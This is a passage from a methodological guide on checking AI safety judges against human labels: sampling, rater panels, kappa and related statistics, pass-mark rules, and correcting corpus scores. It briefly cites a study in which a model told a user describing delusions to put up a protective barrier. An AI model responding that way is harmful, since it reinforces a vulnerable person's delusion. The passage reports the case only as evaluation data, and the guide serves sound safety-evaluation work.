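Testers who plan to adjust the judge's prompt need a separate set of labelled items for that. The safest order is to draw the reporting items first, set them aside, and then tune on other items. The tuning items can be enriched to any degree and need no weights, because nobody will compute a published rate from them.

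A team can inflate its agreement figure by choosing among prompts, even if it never copies a human answer into one. Suppose it tests twenty versions of a prompt on the same 200 items, and each version would agree with people on 85% of the full corpus. If the versions erred independently, the best one would reach about 90% on those items by luck alone. Versions of one prompt share many of their errors, so the actual inflation would be smaller, but it would still always be in the team's favour.

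The split should be by prompt, with all the responses to a prompt on the same side. In *DailySafe*, 16 models answer the same 195 cases, so a random split of the conversations would put many cases on both sides. A judge tuned on one model's answer to a question about a pacemaker would then be tested on another model's answer to the same question, and would probably do better than on a new case.

Once testers have read the disagreements in a reporting set and changed the judge's prompt in response, the set has become a tuning set, and they need to draw a new sample for the next agreement figure. This rule is annoying because a conscientious team will want to study those disagreements. The team can still do so, as long as it publishes the figure for the judge as it was before they read them.

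Human raters need practice items too. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two raters first scored the same 36 pilot items and discussed how to interpret the written rubric. This is good practice, but whatever the raters agree on should also go into the rubric that the judge receives. Otherwise the raters apply a rule that is missing from the judge's rubric, and the resulting disagreements count as the judge's errors.

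### Hiding the judge's verdict

Raters should see the prompt, the response and the rubric, but not the judge's verdict or rationale. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, lists long sessions, large sets of labels and exposure to model suggestions among the things that can change how raters behave. A fluent rationale for calling a response safe is one such suggestion. If the sample is balanced by verdict, testers should shuffle it and not tell raters about the balance, since a rater who knows that the judge flagged half the items may go looking for harm.

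*DailySafe*'s check on its judge was less strict. People audited the judge's decisions, and the published agreement follows a case-by-case inspection of the disagreements. The validation appendix does not state how many people took part or whether they could see the judge's verdicts while making their own.

Rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the measured agreement. When a reviewer rechecks a disagreement, the human label either stays the same or changes to match the judge. Nobody rechecks the items where the person and the judge agreed, so no agreement can become a disagreement. Suppose the people in *DailySafe* at first disagreed with the judge on 45 of the 300 conversations, which is 85% agreement. If they then changed 14 of those labels, the result would be the published 269 matches, or 89.7%. The 45 is invented, and the real initial agreement may have been very close to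 89.7%, but readers can't tell.

Some of those changes of mind would be right, because people overlook things that the judge's output can help them notice. To keep that benefit without the bias, testers can publish the agreement figures from before and after the inspection side by side. They can also mix the disagreements with a random sample of agreements and give them all to a reviewer who doesn't know which verdicts came from the judge. The final figure can then fall as well as rise, because the reviewer may overturn some agreements too.

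Raters should also be blind to each other's scores. In *Decision Sufficiency*, the two raters each scored all 528 items in the main study before discussing any of them.

### How many people should label each response

A fixed number of labels can be spread over many responses with one rater each or fewer responses with several. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research used simulation to find the best split. They fitted a simulator to real data sets in which many people had rated the same items, then used it to simulate two models, one that answers just as the human population does and one with some noise mixed in. They looked for the fewest annotations that would reliably identify the better model. The table gives these minimums at one noise level for the three data sets on offensive or unsafe content.

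| Data | Comparing majority votes | Comparing the full spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 annotations, 1 rater per item | 1,000 annotations, 120 raters per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 annotations, 1 rater per item | 500 annotations, 80 raters per item |
| Offensiveness | 2,500 annotations, 2 raters per item | 1,000 annotations, 140 raters per item |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's own summary of this work, says that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item and that about 1,000 annotations can be enough. Both numbers come mainly from measures like those in the right-hand column. A calibration that compares a judge with a single safe-or-unsafe label is closer to the middle column, where the best use of the budget was more items with only one or two raters per item. In one simulation with 2,500 annotations of toxic comments,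 the better model had the higher majority-vote accuracy 86% of the time with 2,500 items rated once each, and 23% of the time with ten items rated 250 times each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) had similarly found that, for ranking systems, rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, makes the advice on majority votes look less settled. It accounts for each person rating many items and bringing the same habits to all of them. When the simulation kept the toxic comments in batches, each with its own raters, the number of annotations needed to compare majority votes rose from 500 to 2,500, though one rater per item was still best. On the chatbot safety and offensiveness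 data, the reliable majority-vote designs with the fewest annotations used 40 and 100 raters per item, and 5,000 and 10,000 annotations in total. Whatever the right number of raters turns out to be, testers should spread each rater's items across the whole sample and record who labelled what, so that one strict rater doesn't determine the labels for a whole topic.

These studies all compare systems to find which is better. A calibration instead estimates a judge's error rates, and relying on a single rater for that is risky when harm is rare. Suppose a careful rater wrongly marks 3% of safe responses as unsafe. In the random sample of 200 responses with four unsafe ones, that adds about six wrong "unsafe" labels to the four correct ones. The judge correctly passes nearly all of those six responses, but the calibration counts each pass as a miss, so the judge's apparent sensitivity drops from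 90% to about 40%.

With two independent raters, and a third who settles disagreements, the expected number of wrong labels falls to about 0.5 and the apparent sensitivity rises to about 80%. The third rater needs to review only about 6% of the safe responses. These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently, which they won't when a response is itself confusing. The improvement is still a strong reason to make two raters and a tiebreaker the default for a safety calibration, even though the simulations might suggest using one rater and more items.

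Larger panels make sense when testers want to measure how much opinions vary. *GrandGuard* (2026), a paper on chatbot safety for elderly people, collected 20 judgements per item from 60 online participants and took the majority vote. Each participant labelled 33 or 34 responses, so the panel covered about 100 responses. The same number of judgements would have covered about 1,000 responses with two raters each.

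### Which people

Raters need enough knowledge to recognise the harm that the rubric describes. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that clinical safety often calls for domain experts because other people cannot reliably spot subtle but dangerous errors, whereas users may be the better judges of whether an answer is helpful. Agreement among non-experts is weak evidence that their safety labels are correct. Three lay raters can all approve an answer with a wrong drug dose because it is neatly formatted, and a model judge that misses the same error will then agree closely with them.

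Expert raters also need training and checking. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), expert reviewers of mental-health conversations went through two calibration rounds. Six of the seven improved by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh got worse, had the lowest overall agreement at 69.5%, and was excluded. Removing a rater who can't apply the rubric is reasonable, but it also raises the measured agreement. Testers should therefore set the exclusion rule in advance, apply it only to practice items, report how many raters they dropped, and never drop a rater for disagreeing with the judge.

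Even the six labelers who stayed agreed with each other on only 75.6% of labels on average, which is the baseline for a judge's agreement with human labels.

### Settling disagreements

*Decision Sufficiency* had a written rule for which items its two raters should reconsider together. An item went back if the raters' 0-to-3 scores for safety or policy adherence differed by at least two points, if they chose different labels or actions, or if their overall scores were far enough apart. The rule sent back 100 of the 528 items, and the researchers averaged the two raters' scores for the rest.

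A fixed rule is much better than letting raters revisit whatever they like, but averaging scores that differ by one point doesn't work for a binary verdict. If 2 means acceptable and 1 means unacceptable, raters who differ by one point have reached opposite verdicts. Every disagreement over a safe-or-unsafe label therefore has to go to adjudication. A joint discussion between the same two raters tends to favour whoever is more senior or more stubborn, so an independent third reviewer is preferable where the budget allows.

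For safety-critical errors that can be checked against outside facts, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends stricter treatment, such as expert review, external verification and conservative thresholds. One conservative rule is to label a response unsafe if any rater does. This is defensible for a drug interaction, but it changes what the human label means. The share of responses labeled unsafe goes up with every added rater, and a judge with an ordinary rubric will appear to miss more of them. Testers should keep the original labels whether or not they use this rule, because adjudicated labels alone don't show how often the raters disagreed.

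### Responses with more than one defensible label

Some disagreements remain because the rubric supports both answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater would accept more than one rating. In most calibrations the rater must still pick one, and human raters and model judges may not pick in the same way.

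An invented example shows how this can favour the wrong judge. Of 100 responses, 70 are clearly safe, 10 are clearly unsafe, and 20 could go either way. When they have to choose, the human raters label all 20 safe. Judge A would sort the responses into the same three groups as the raters, but labels the 20 borderline ones unsafe when forced to choose, so it agrees with the raters on 80% of responses. Judge B labels the 20 safe but misses half of the clearly unsafe responses. It agrees with the raters on 95%, so the testers choose it. A sentence in the rubric on how to label borderline cases would have raised judge A's agreement to 100%.

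Guerdan and colleagues tested for this effect with eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. They asked the judges both for a single rating and for every rating that could reasonably apply. They then checked whether the judge ranked first by each agreement measure was also the best at filtering content or estimating prevalence. On a toxicity task, the single-rating method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. When all the reasonable ratings were counted, Mistral Small was best, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

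The 30% depends on an assumption about the human raters. The existing data sets contained only single choices, so the researchers simulated how often someone who picked one label would also have accepted the other, using the range of rates they had measured in the judges. When they assumed this was rare, the best single-choice measure selected judges nearly as good as those their own method selected. The models are also old, so the ranking doesn't show which judge to use today. The mechanism should still apply to newer models, because single choices don't record whether a rater would also have accepted the other label. If 30% of raters answer "unsafe", those raters might all be certain, or 60% of all raters might be torn and half of those happened to answer "unsafe".

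The first and easiest of Guerdan and colleagues' recommendations is to state in the rubric what raters should do when both labels are reasonable, or to add a clearly defined "maybe". *HAS-Bench* does the former by instructing its safety judge to default to safe unless there is clear evidence of an unsafe pattern. This makes the score more lenient, but readers can see the rule, and human raters with the same rubric will follow it too. Where testers can't settle borderline cases in the rubric, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for all the labels they would accept. For a sample already labelled with single choices, a second round that asked for both a single label and all acceptable labels on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

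### A worked template

*HAS-Bench*'s plan for auditing its judge divides 600 items among the six things the judge scores.

| What the judge decides | Scale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement about the outcome holds | Pass or fail | 120 |
| How good a clarifying question was | 0 to 2 | 90 |
| Whether the agent used a person's feedback | Yes or no | 90 |
| Whether a request for approval was justified | 0 to 2 | 60 |
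| Whether an action was safe | Safe or unsafe | 120 |
| Whether a participant took the initiative | Yes or no | 120 |

Two reviewers label each item independently, and a third resolves disagreements. This requires 1,200 labels before adjudication, or about 300 from each of the four reviewers. The plan also specifies the agreement statistic for each row in advance.

Only 120 of the 600 items concern safety. The plan splits these evenly between safe and unsafe actions so that the more common label does not dominate the accuracy figure. Sixty unsafe actions are far more than a random draw would usually provide, but an even spread over the benchmark's six domains leaves ten in each. That is too few to tell whether the judge is worse at scoring, for example, airline bookings than coding.

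Balancing the sample also requires someone to sort the actions into safe and unsafe before the reviewers label them. If they sort by the judge's verdicts, the sample is balanced by verdict and its results need weights. A tester who uses this plan for the running example could draw 100 of the 1,200 flagged responses and 100 of the 8,800 passed ones, and should then record weights of 12 and 88 next to the labels. Without these weights, readers can't estimate the judge's sensitivity from the published counts.

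*HAS-Bench* also reports results from a human check. Four reviewers shared 79 of the benchmark's scenarios, with three people independently assessing whether each one was realistic and usable. Their exact agreement was 78%, but this figure doesn't measure agreement between people and the judge.

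## Computing the agreement figures and setting a pass mark

An agreement figure is quick to compute once every response in the calibration sample has a human label and a verdict from the judge. Choosing the right figure is harder, because the usual ones depend on the sample as well as on the judge. Testers then have to decide how high the figure must be, and a judge that passes under one common rule can fail under another.

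### One real table, worked by hand

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for getting models that accept speech to refuse harmful spoken requests. The paper uses a language model to judge which responses are unsafe, and it reports an unusually complete check of that judge. Annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
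|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Human label: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

**Percent agreement** is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match: (183 + 271) / 500 = 90.8%.

Some of those matches would happen by luck. The judge flagged 45.2% of the responses and people labelled 37.2% unsafe. Two raters who gave out labels at those rates without reading anything would both say "unsafe" on 0.452 × 0.372 = 16.8% of responses and both say "safe" on 0.548 × 0.628 = 34.4%, so they would agree on 51.2%. **Cohen's kappa** measures how far the judge got from that level towards perfect agreement:

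kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.81

The judge's sensitivity is 183/186, or 98%, and its specificity is 271/314, or 86%. Neither percent agreement nor kappa shows this difference. If the counts of 43 false positives and 3 false negatives were swapped, agreement would still be 90.8% and kappa would still be 0.81, but the judge would miss 43 of 226 unsafe responses, or 19%.

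Lin and colleagues also read the 43 false alarms and found the same pattern in all of them. The model clearly refuses, then explains why the request is dangerous or suggests a legitimate alternative, and the judge flags the response because of its topic. This finding is more useful than any of the statistics, since the next team can learn from it what to fix in the judge's prompt.

### What the sampling does to these figures

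Lin and colleagues stratified the sample by where the responses came from, not by the judge's verdict, which would have distorted the sensitivity and specificity. The sample covers five speech models with and without the defence, plus one of those models under two kinds of attack. The sensitivity and specificity are therefore averages over this mix of models and conditions, and the 37.2% prevalence also depends on it.

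The judge's average specificity of 86% doesn't apply to every test. At that specificity, it would flag about 14% of responses even if all of them were safe. But on spoken versions of a standard set of harmful requests, it flagged only 2.9% of one undefended model's responses, and 0.6% with the defence on, so its specificity there must be far higher.

Lin and colleagues call the judge's bias "strictly one-sided" and conclude that their results, if anything, understate the benefit of the defence. The three misses make "strictly" slightly too strong. The conclusion about the benefit holds if the judge raises false alarms at least as often on defended responses as on undefended ones. This is plausible because defended models refuse more and all the false alarms are refusals, but confirming it would require separate tables for defended and undefended responses.

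### More than two raters, or more than two labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. **Krippendorff's alpha** works with any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and can handle ordered scales. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all the raters. For Lin and colleagues' table, alpha is also 0.81, so testers with two raters and two labels usually have little reason to prefer one measure over the other. Testers need alpha when three or more people label each response, or when different people label different parts of the sample.

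For a judge that scores harm from 0 to 3, testers should use **weighted kappa**, which penalises a three-point disagreement more than a one-point disagreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes two versions. A two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. Testers should say which version they used. If the evaluation later converts the scores to safe or unsafe, they should also compute ordinary kappa on those verdicts, because scores only one point apart can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

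Weighted kappa can still be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11, which is worse than chance. On another measure in the study, where the values were widely spread, linear weighted kappa was 0.91.

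### Kappa belongs to a judge and a sample together

The same thing happens with two labels when unsafe responses are rare. The table shows results for the judge from the running example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, as only the prevalence changes. The last column is for a judge that never flags anything.

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | Agreement of a judge that never flags |
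|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 50% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 80% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 90% |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 95% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 | 98% |

Percent agreement rises slightly down the table while kappa falls by more than half. At 2% prevalence the judge flags 6.7% of responses, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.067 + 0.98 × 0.933 = 91.6%. The maximum possible improvement over chance is therefore only 8.4 points, and the judge achieves 3.3.

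Medical researchers have known about this for decades and call it the kappa paradox. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compared two sources of health records in a random sample of patients, 8.4% of whom had had a heart attack, and in a restricted sample, where 29.8% had. The two sources disagreed on about 5% of patients in the random sample and 12% in the restricted one, but kappa was higher in the restricted sample.

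The low kappa reflects a real problem for anyone who wants to act on individual flags, because at 2% prevalence only about a quarter of this judge's flags are right. But the figure of 0.40 depends on prevalence as well as on the judge, and the same judge would get 0.85 on a balanced sample.

Some researchers have switched to other statistics. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports percent agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two labels, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one. At 2% prevalence, the judge in the table scores 0.90 on PABAK and 0.94 on AC1, while the judge that never flags anything scores 0.96 and 0.98. Both statistics therefore rank a useless judge above a fairly good one, whereas kappa gives the useless judge exactly 0.

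Readers also need the label rates to convert one agreement figure into another. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behaviour such as flattery, reports a kappa of 0.71 and 86.7% agreement between judge and people. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models notice flawed questions, reports the same kappa with 78% agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on 84.9% of items in one benchmark but had a kappa of only 0.51. The paper attributes this to balanced labels, which seems backwards. With two balanced labels, chance agreement is 50%, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. A kappa of 0.51 implies chance agreement of about 69%, so the labels must have been unbalanced.

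### Two checks in which one figure hid a failure

In the first trial of *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, three models each answered 18 items, producing 54 responses. The table shows the judge's agreement with the author's labels alongside the agreement it would have reached by always giving the author's most common label.

| What the judge labelled | Agreement | Always the commonest label | Kappa |
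|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 |
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 |

The judge matched the author's label on none of the 11 responses the author had marked as risky, and on only three of the seven that broke the policy. A summary that gave only the 88.9% and the 98.1% would hide these failures. The 0.79 for refusals is weak evidence of agreement, since it depends on just two refusals.

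The author then had three judge models label the same responses, with and without the expected answer in the prompt. The best judge agreed with 77.8% of the task-success labels, above the 66.7% baseline. It scored better by never using "partial success", a label that the evaluation needed and that the author had given to 11 of the 54 responses.

Averaging over several criteria can also hide a failure. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies, with a kappa of 0.80, and then agreed on a consensus label. Overall kappa with that consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

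Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across the criteria. Gemini matched the human labels perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is fairly easy to check. The majority vote of the three judges did worst, at 0.34, on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, which is a serious harm. In one case, a user claimed to have magical powers and to see hostile green shadows, and Llama told them to put up a protective barrier.

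Pooling questions can even produce a high kappa when the judge agrees with people no more than chance would predict on each one. Suppose people answer "yes" to one question for 90% of replies and to another for 10%. A judge that always says "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, without reading any replies, agrees with people 90% of the time. Over both questions together, half the answers are "yes", so chance agreement is 50% and the pooled kappa is 0.80, although the kappa for each question separately is 0.

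### Which figures a protocol should ask for

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes validity (agreement with a gold standard) from reliability (agreement between raters when there is no gold standard). A calibration treats the human label as the gold standard, so sensitivity and specificity are the natural figures for the judge. Kappa and alpha are better suited to comparing the human raters with each other.

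Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, go further and argue against using kappa to choose a judge at all. In one of their examples, from Meta, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Percent agreement favours B, by 89.5% to 84.7%, and so does kappa, by 0.42 to 0.38. Collot and colleagues nevertheless choose A, because it is better at showing differences between models. If one model's true violation rate is 10 points above another's, the gap that a judge reports will on average be 10 points multiplied by

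J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B, and the reported gaps are about 6 and 5 points respectively. The recommended figure to publish is balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which always ranks judges in the same order as J.

Balanced accuracy is a good way to choose between judges for model comparisons. In a simulation, it picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for percent agreement, though many of the simulated judges were too poor for a tester to consider. As a reported figure, it has the same weakness as kappa, because a judge with 98% sensitivity and 86% specificity gets the same value as one with 86% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Testers need a single number to rank judges, but a report on one judge can give both of its error rates.

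A protocol should therefore ask for the following, separately for each criterion and for each model or condition that gets its own score:

- the four counts, with weights if the sample needs them
- sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals
- kappa or alpha between the human raters, computed before they settled their disagreements
- next to any percent agreement, the figure for a judge that always gives the most common label

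Testers can also report the kappa between judge and human labels, as long as they state the prevalence in the sample. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement together because chance-corrected figures are hard to interpret when labels are skewed. Reporting all three is better than reporting any one alone, but it does not replace reporting the two error rates.

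### Setting a pass mark

An invented calibration shows how the rules differ. Three trained raters label 200 randomly drawn responses, and the majority calls 20 of them unsafe. The judge flags 18 of these 20 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 180, which gives it 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and a kappa of 0.74 with the majority label. Each rater is outvoted on six responses, two that the majority calls unsafe and four that it calls safe. All 11 of the judge's errors are on responses where the three raters agreed.

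**Verbal labels.** Many papers interpret kappa with a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. It labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". The judge would meet a protocol's requirement for "substantial" agreement, but the same judge would be labeled "almost perfect" at 50% prevalence and only "fair" at 2%.

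*Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* notes that Landis and Koch described their scale as an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper. They didn't intend it as a general standard. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* advises against such scales because acceptable agreement depends on the use, people apply the labels to statistics they weren't made for, and the labels don't account for statistical uncertainty. Researchers also label the same values differently. *AdversaBench* (2026), which tests automated attacks on models, calls a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 "moderate". A label also doesn't show whether the ratings are correct. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* makes the same point about kappa itself.

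A more sensible rule requires the judge to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. Huang and colleagues had six annotators label 90 responses, with two annotators labelling each response. Kappa was 0.76 between the annotators and 0.71 between annotators and judge, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the judge was about as consistent with people as people were with each other. With only 90 responses, the 95% interval around 0.76 is roughly 0.62 to 0.90, so the study can't rule out a considerably larger gap.

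Their second study, with 20 new responses for each of nine criteria, was less favourable. Overall, kappa was 0.73 between people and 0.65 between people and the judge. On flattery, people reached 0.76 with each other but only 0.44 with the judge. On whether a model imitated human speech habits, people agreed more with the judge (0.65) than with each other (0.47). Twenty responses per criterion are too few to trust any one of these figures, but they are a good reason to apply the rule to each criterion as well as to the overall average.

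The rule also depends on what the judge is compared with. In the invented calibration, the average kappa between two raters is 0.69. The judge's kappa is 0.74 with the majority label but only 0.61 with a single rater. The majority label is less noisy than any one person's labels, so comparing 0.74 with 0.69 wrongly makes the judge look better than a human rater. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their judge with individual annotators. Reese and colleagues compare theirs with a consensus, so Gemini probably falls further short of human agreement than the gap between its 0.75 and the human 0.80 suggests.

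**The alternative annotator test.** Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace this informal comparison with a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label a random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too.
2. The tester sets one rater aside. For each item, the tester computes the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the rater set aside.
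3. The tester counts how often the judge does at least as well as that rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's rate is higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
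5. The tester repeats this for every rater and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

In the invented calibration, each rater does better than the judge on the judge's 11 errors, worse on the six responses where that rater was outvoted, and equally well on the other 183. The judge therefore does at least as well as the rater on 94.5% of responses, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 97%. The gap of 2.5 points is well within the strictest suggested allowance of 10 points (t = −3.6), so the judge counts as beating all three raters and passes.

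A judge that never flags anything would also pass. Each rater does better than this judge on the 14 unsafe responses that all three raters recognised, and worse on the four safe responses that only that rater flagged. The gap is 5 points, again within the allowance (t = −2.4). When the prevalence is below ε, a judge that flags nothing can always pass if the sample is large enough. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified test for imbalanced labels, and safety testers shouldn't use the basic one without it.

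The result also depends on the number of items. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-4o did at least as well as the average rater on 77% of items in each of two data sets, but it passed on the one with 880 items and failed on the one with 120. They also warn that a judge can pass because the raters were poor, which is true of any rule based on human agreement.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from an overlapping team, no longer requires the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly resamples the items, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha for the panel falls too far. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. In the invented calibration it would rise by about 20%, from 0.31 to 0.37, so the judge fails. The judge that never flags would more than double it. This test therefore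 seems a much better choice when harm is rare. It is also hard to pass. Across 20 data sets, 18 models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each.

A protocol can instead set minimums for sensitivity and specificity, and require the lower end of each 95% confidence interval to be above its minimum. If the minimums are 80% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity, the judge passes on specificity, where its interval runs from about 91% to 97%. It fails overall because its sensitivity of 18 out of 20 has an interval from about 70% to 97%. Lin and colleagues' judge would pass on sensitivity, which is at least 95%, but fail on specificity, which could be as low as 82%.

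Using the lower end makes a lucky pass much less likely. A judge that really catches 70% of unsafe responses would still catch at least 16 of 20, or 80% of the sample, about one time in four. The stricter rule requires it to catch all 20, which would happen less than once in a thousand tries. But a judge that really catches 95% would also fail about two times in three with only 20 unsafe responses. Labelling more of them would fix this for the stronger judge but would not help the weaker one pass.

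The interval has to reflect how the data were collected. *Adversarial Pragmatics* resampled its 18 items rather than its 54 responses, because three answers to the same item aren't independent. The resulting interval for safety risk was −0.09 to 0.33. The interval for refusals was much narrower, at 0.76 to 0.79, but that means very little because the sample contained only two refusals.

| Rule | Judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity | Judge that never flags |
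|---|---|---|
| "Substantial" kappa with the majority label | Passes (0.74) | Fails (0) |
| Human agreement, judge against majority | Passes (0.74 against 0.69) | Fails |
| Human agreement, judge against single raters | Fails (0.61 against 0.69) | Fails |
| Alternative annotator test, ε = 0.1 | Passes | Passes |
| AltRA-Test, default margin | Fails | Fails |
| Lower end of sensitivity at least 80% | Fails (70%) | Fails |

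For a safety score, the best of these rules is to set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity. Unlike kappa, these two measures do not change with prevalence, and separate minimums let the protocol be stricter about whichever error matters more. The protocol should set a high minimum for sensitivity if a developer wants to show that a model is safe, and for specificity if researchers want to show that an attack works. The International Network's guide and STREAM could both add such a rule without changing how testers collect labels.

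Human agreement is still useful for deciding where to set the minimums. In the invented calibration, each rater flags 18 of the 20 unsafe responses, the same number as the judge, even though the rater's own vote counts towards the majority. A minimum sensitivity of 95% would be higher than the 90% the raters themselves achieve, and it would be better to improve the rubric. On safe responses, each rater makes four mistakes and the judge makes nine, so it is reasonable to ask for a judge with fewer false alarms.

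## Correcting the corpus score, and how precision depends on sample size and corpus size

A judge can meet every minimum in its protocol and still produce a misleading overall score. Once testers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can remove most of the bias with a short formula. The precision of the corrected score is harder to determine, and it depends much more on how many responses people have labelled than on how many the judge has scored.

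### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A flagged response is either an unsafe one that the judge caught or a safe one that it flagged by mistake. If t is the true share of unsafe responses in the corpus, the share p that the judge flags will on average be

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the corrected score:

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

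Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

In the running example, the judge flags 12% of 10,000 responses and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected score is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 = 8.2%. The testers can now fill in the cells that had question marks.

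| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would label unsafe | 741 | 82 | 823 |
| People would label safe | 459 | 8,718 | 9,177 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

About 38% of the flags are false alarms. The judge also misses 82 unsafe responses, but that is far too few to offset them.

False alarms and misses cancel out when the true share is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is one third for this judge. The raw score is too high when the true share is below that value and too low when it is above.

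*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect model safety, shows why this matters. Its judge matched the human labels on 234 of 270 responses, with 10 false alarms and 26 misses. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, and concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds. But it divides both counts by all 270 responses, rather than dividing false alarms by the safe responses and misses by the unsafe ones. The judge's published precision of 94.4% implies about 196 unsafe responses and 74 safe ones, so the judge got between 13% and 14% of each group wrong. At those error rates, false alarms and misses cancel when about half of the responses are unsafe. The raw attack success rates are therefore too low for models that fail more than half the time, as in the sample, and too high for models that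 fail less often.

Lee and colleagues' definitions are easy to misapply here because they swap sensitivity and specificity when "correct" means "safe". Their formula takes the share of responses that the judge passes and returns the share that are safe: (0.88 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 91.8%, which agrees with 8.2% unsafe. A tester who enters the flagged share of 12% but keeps the same definitions of sensitivity and specificity gets 2.4% unsafe, which looks plausible but is too low by a factor of 3.5.

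### How precise the corrected score is

So far the two error rates have counted as exact, but testers estimate them from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that accounts for this. With "unsafe" as the positive class, it is

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − t)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where

- N is the number of responses in the corpus and p is the share the judge flags
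- t is the corrected share of unsafe responses
- q₀ is the specificity and m₀ is the number of calibration items that people labelled safe
- q₁ is the sensitivity and m₁ is the number that people labelled unsafe

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate.

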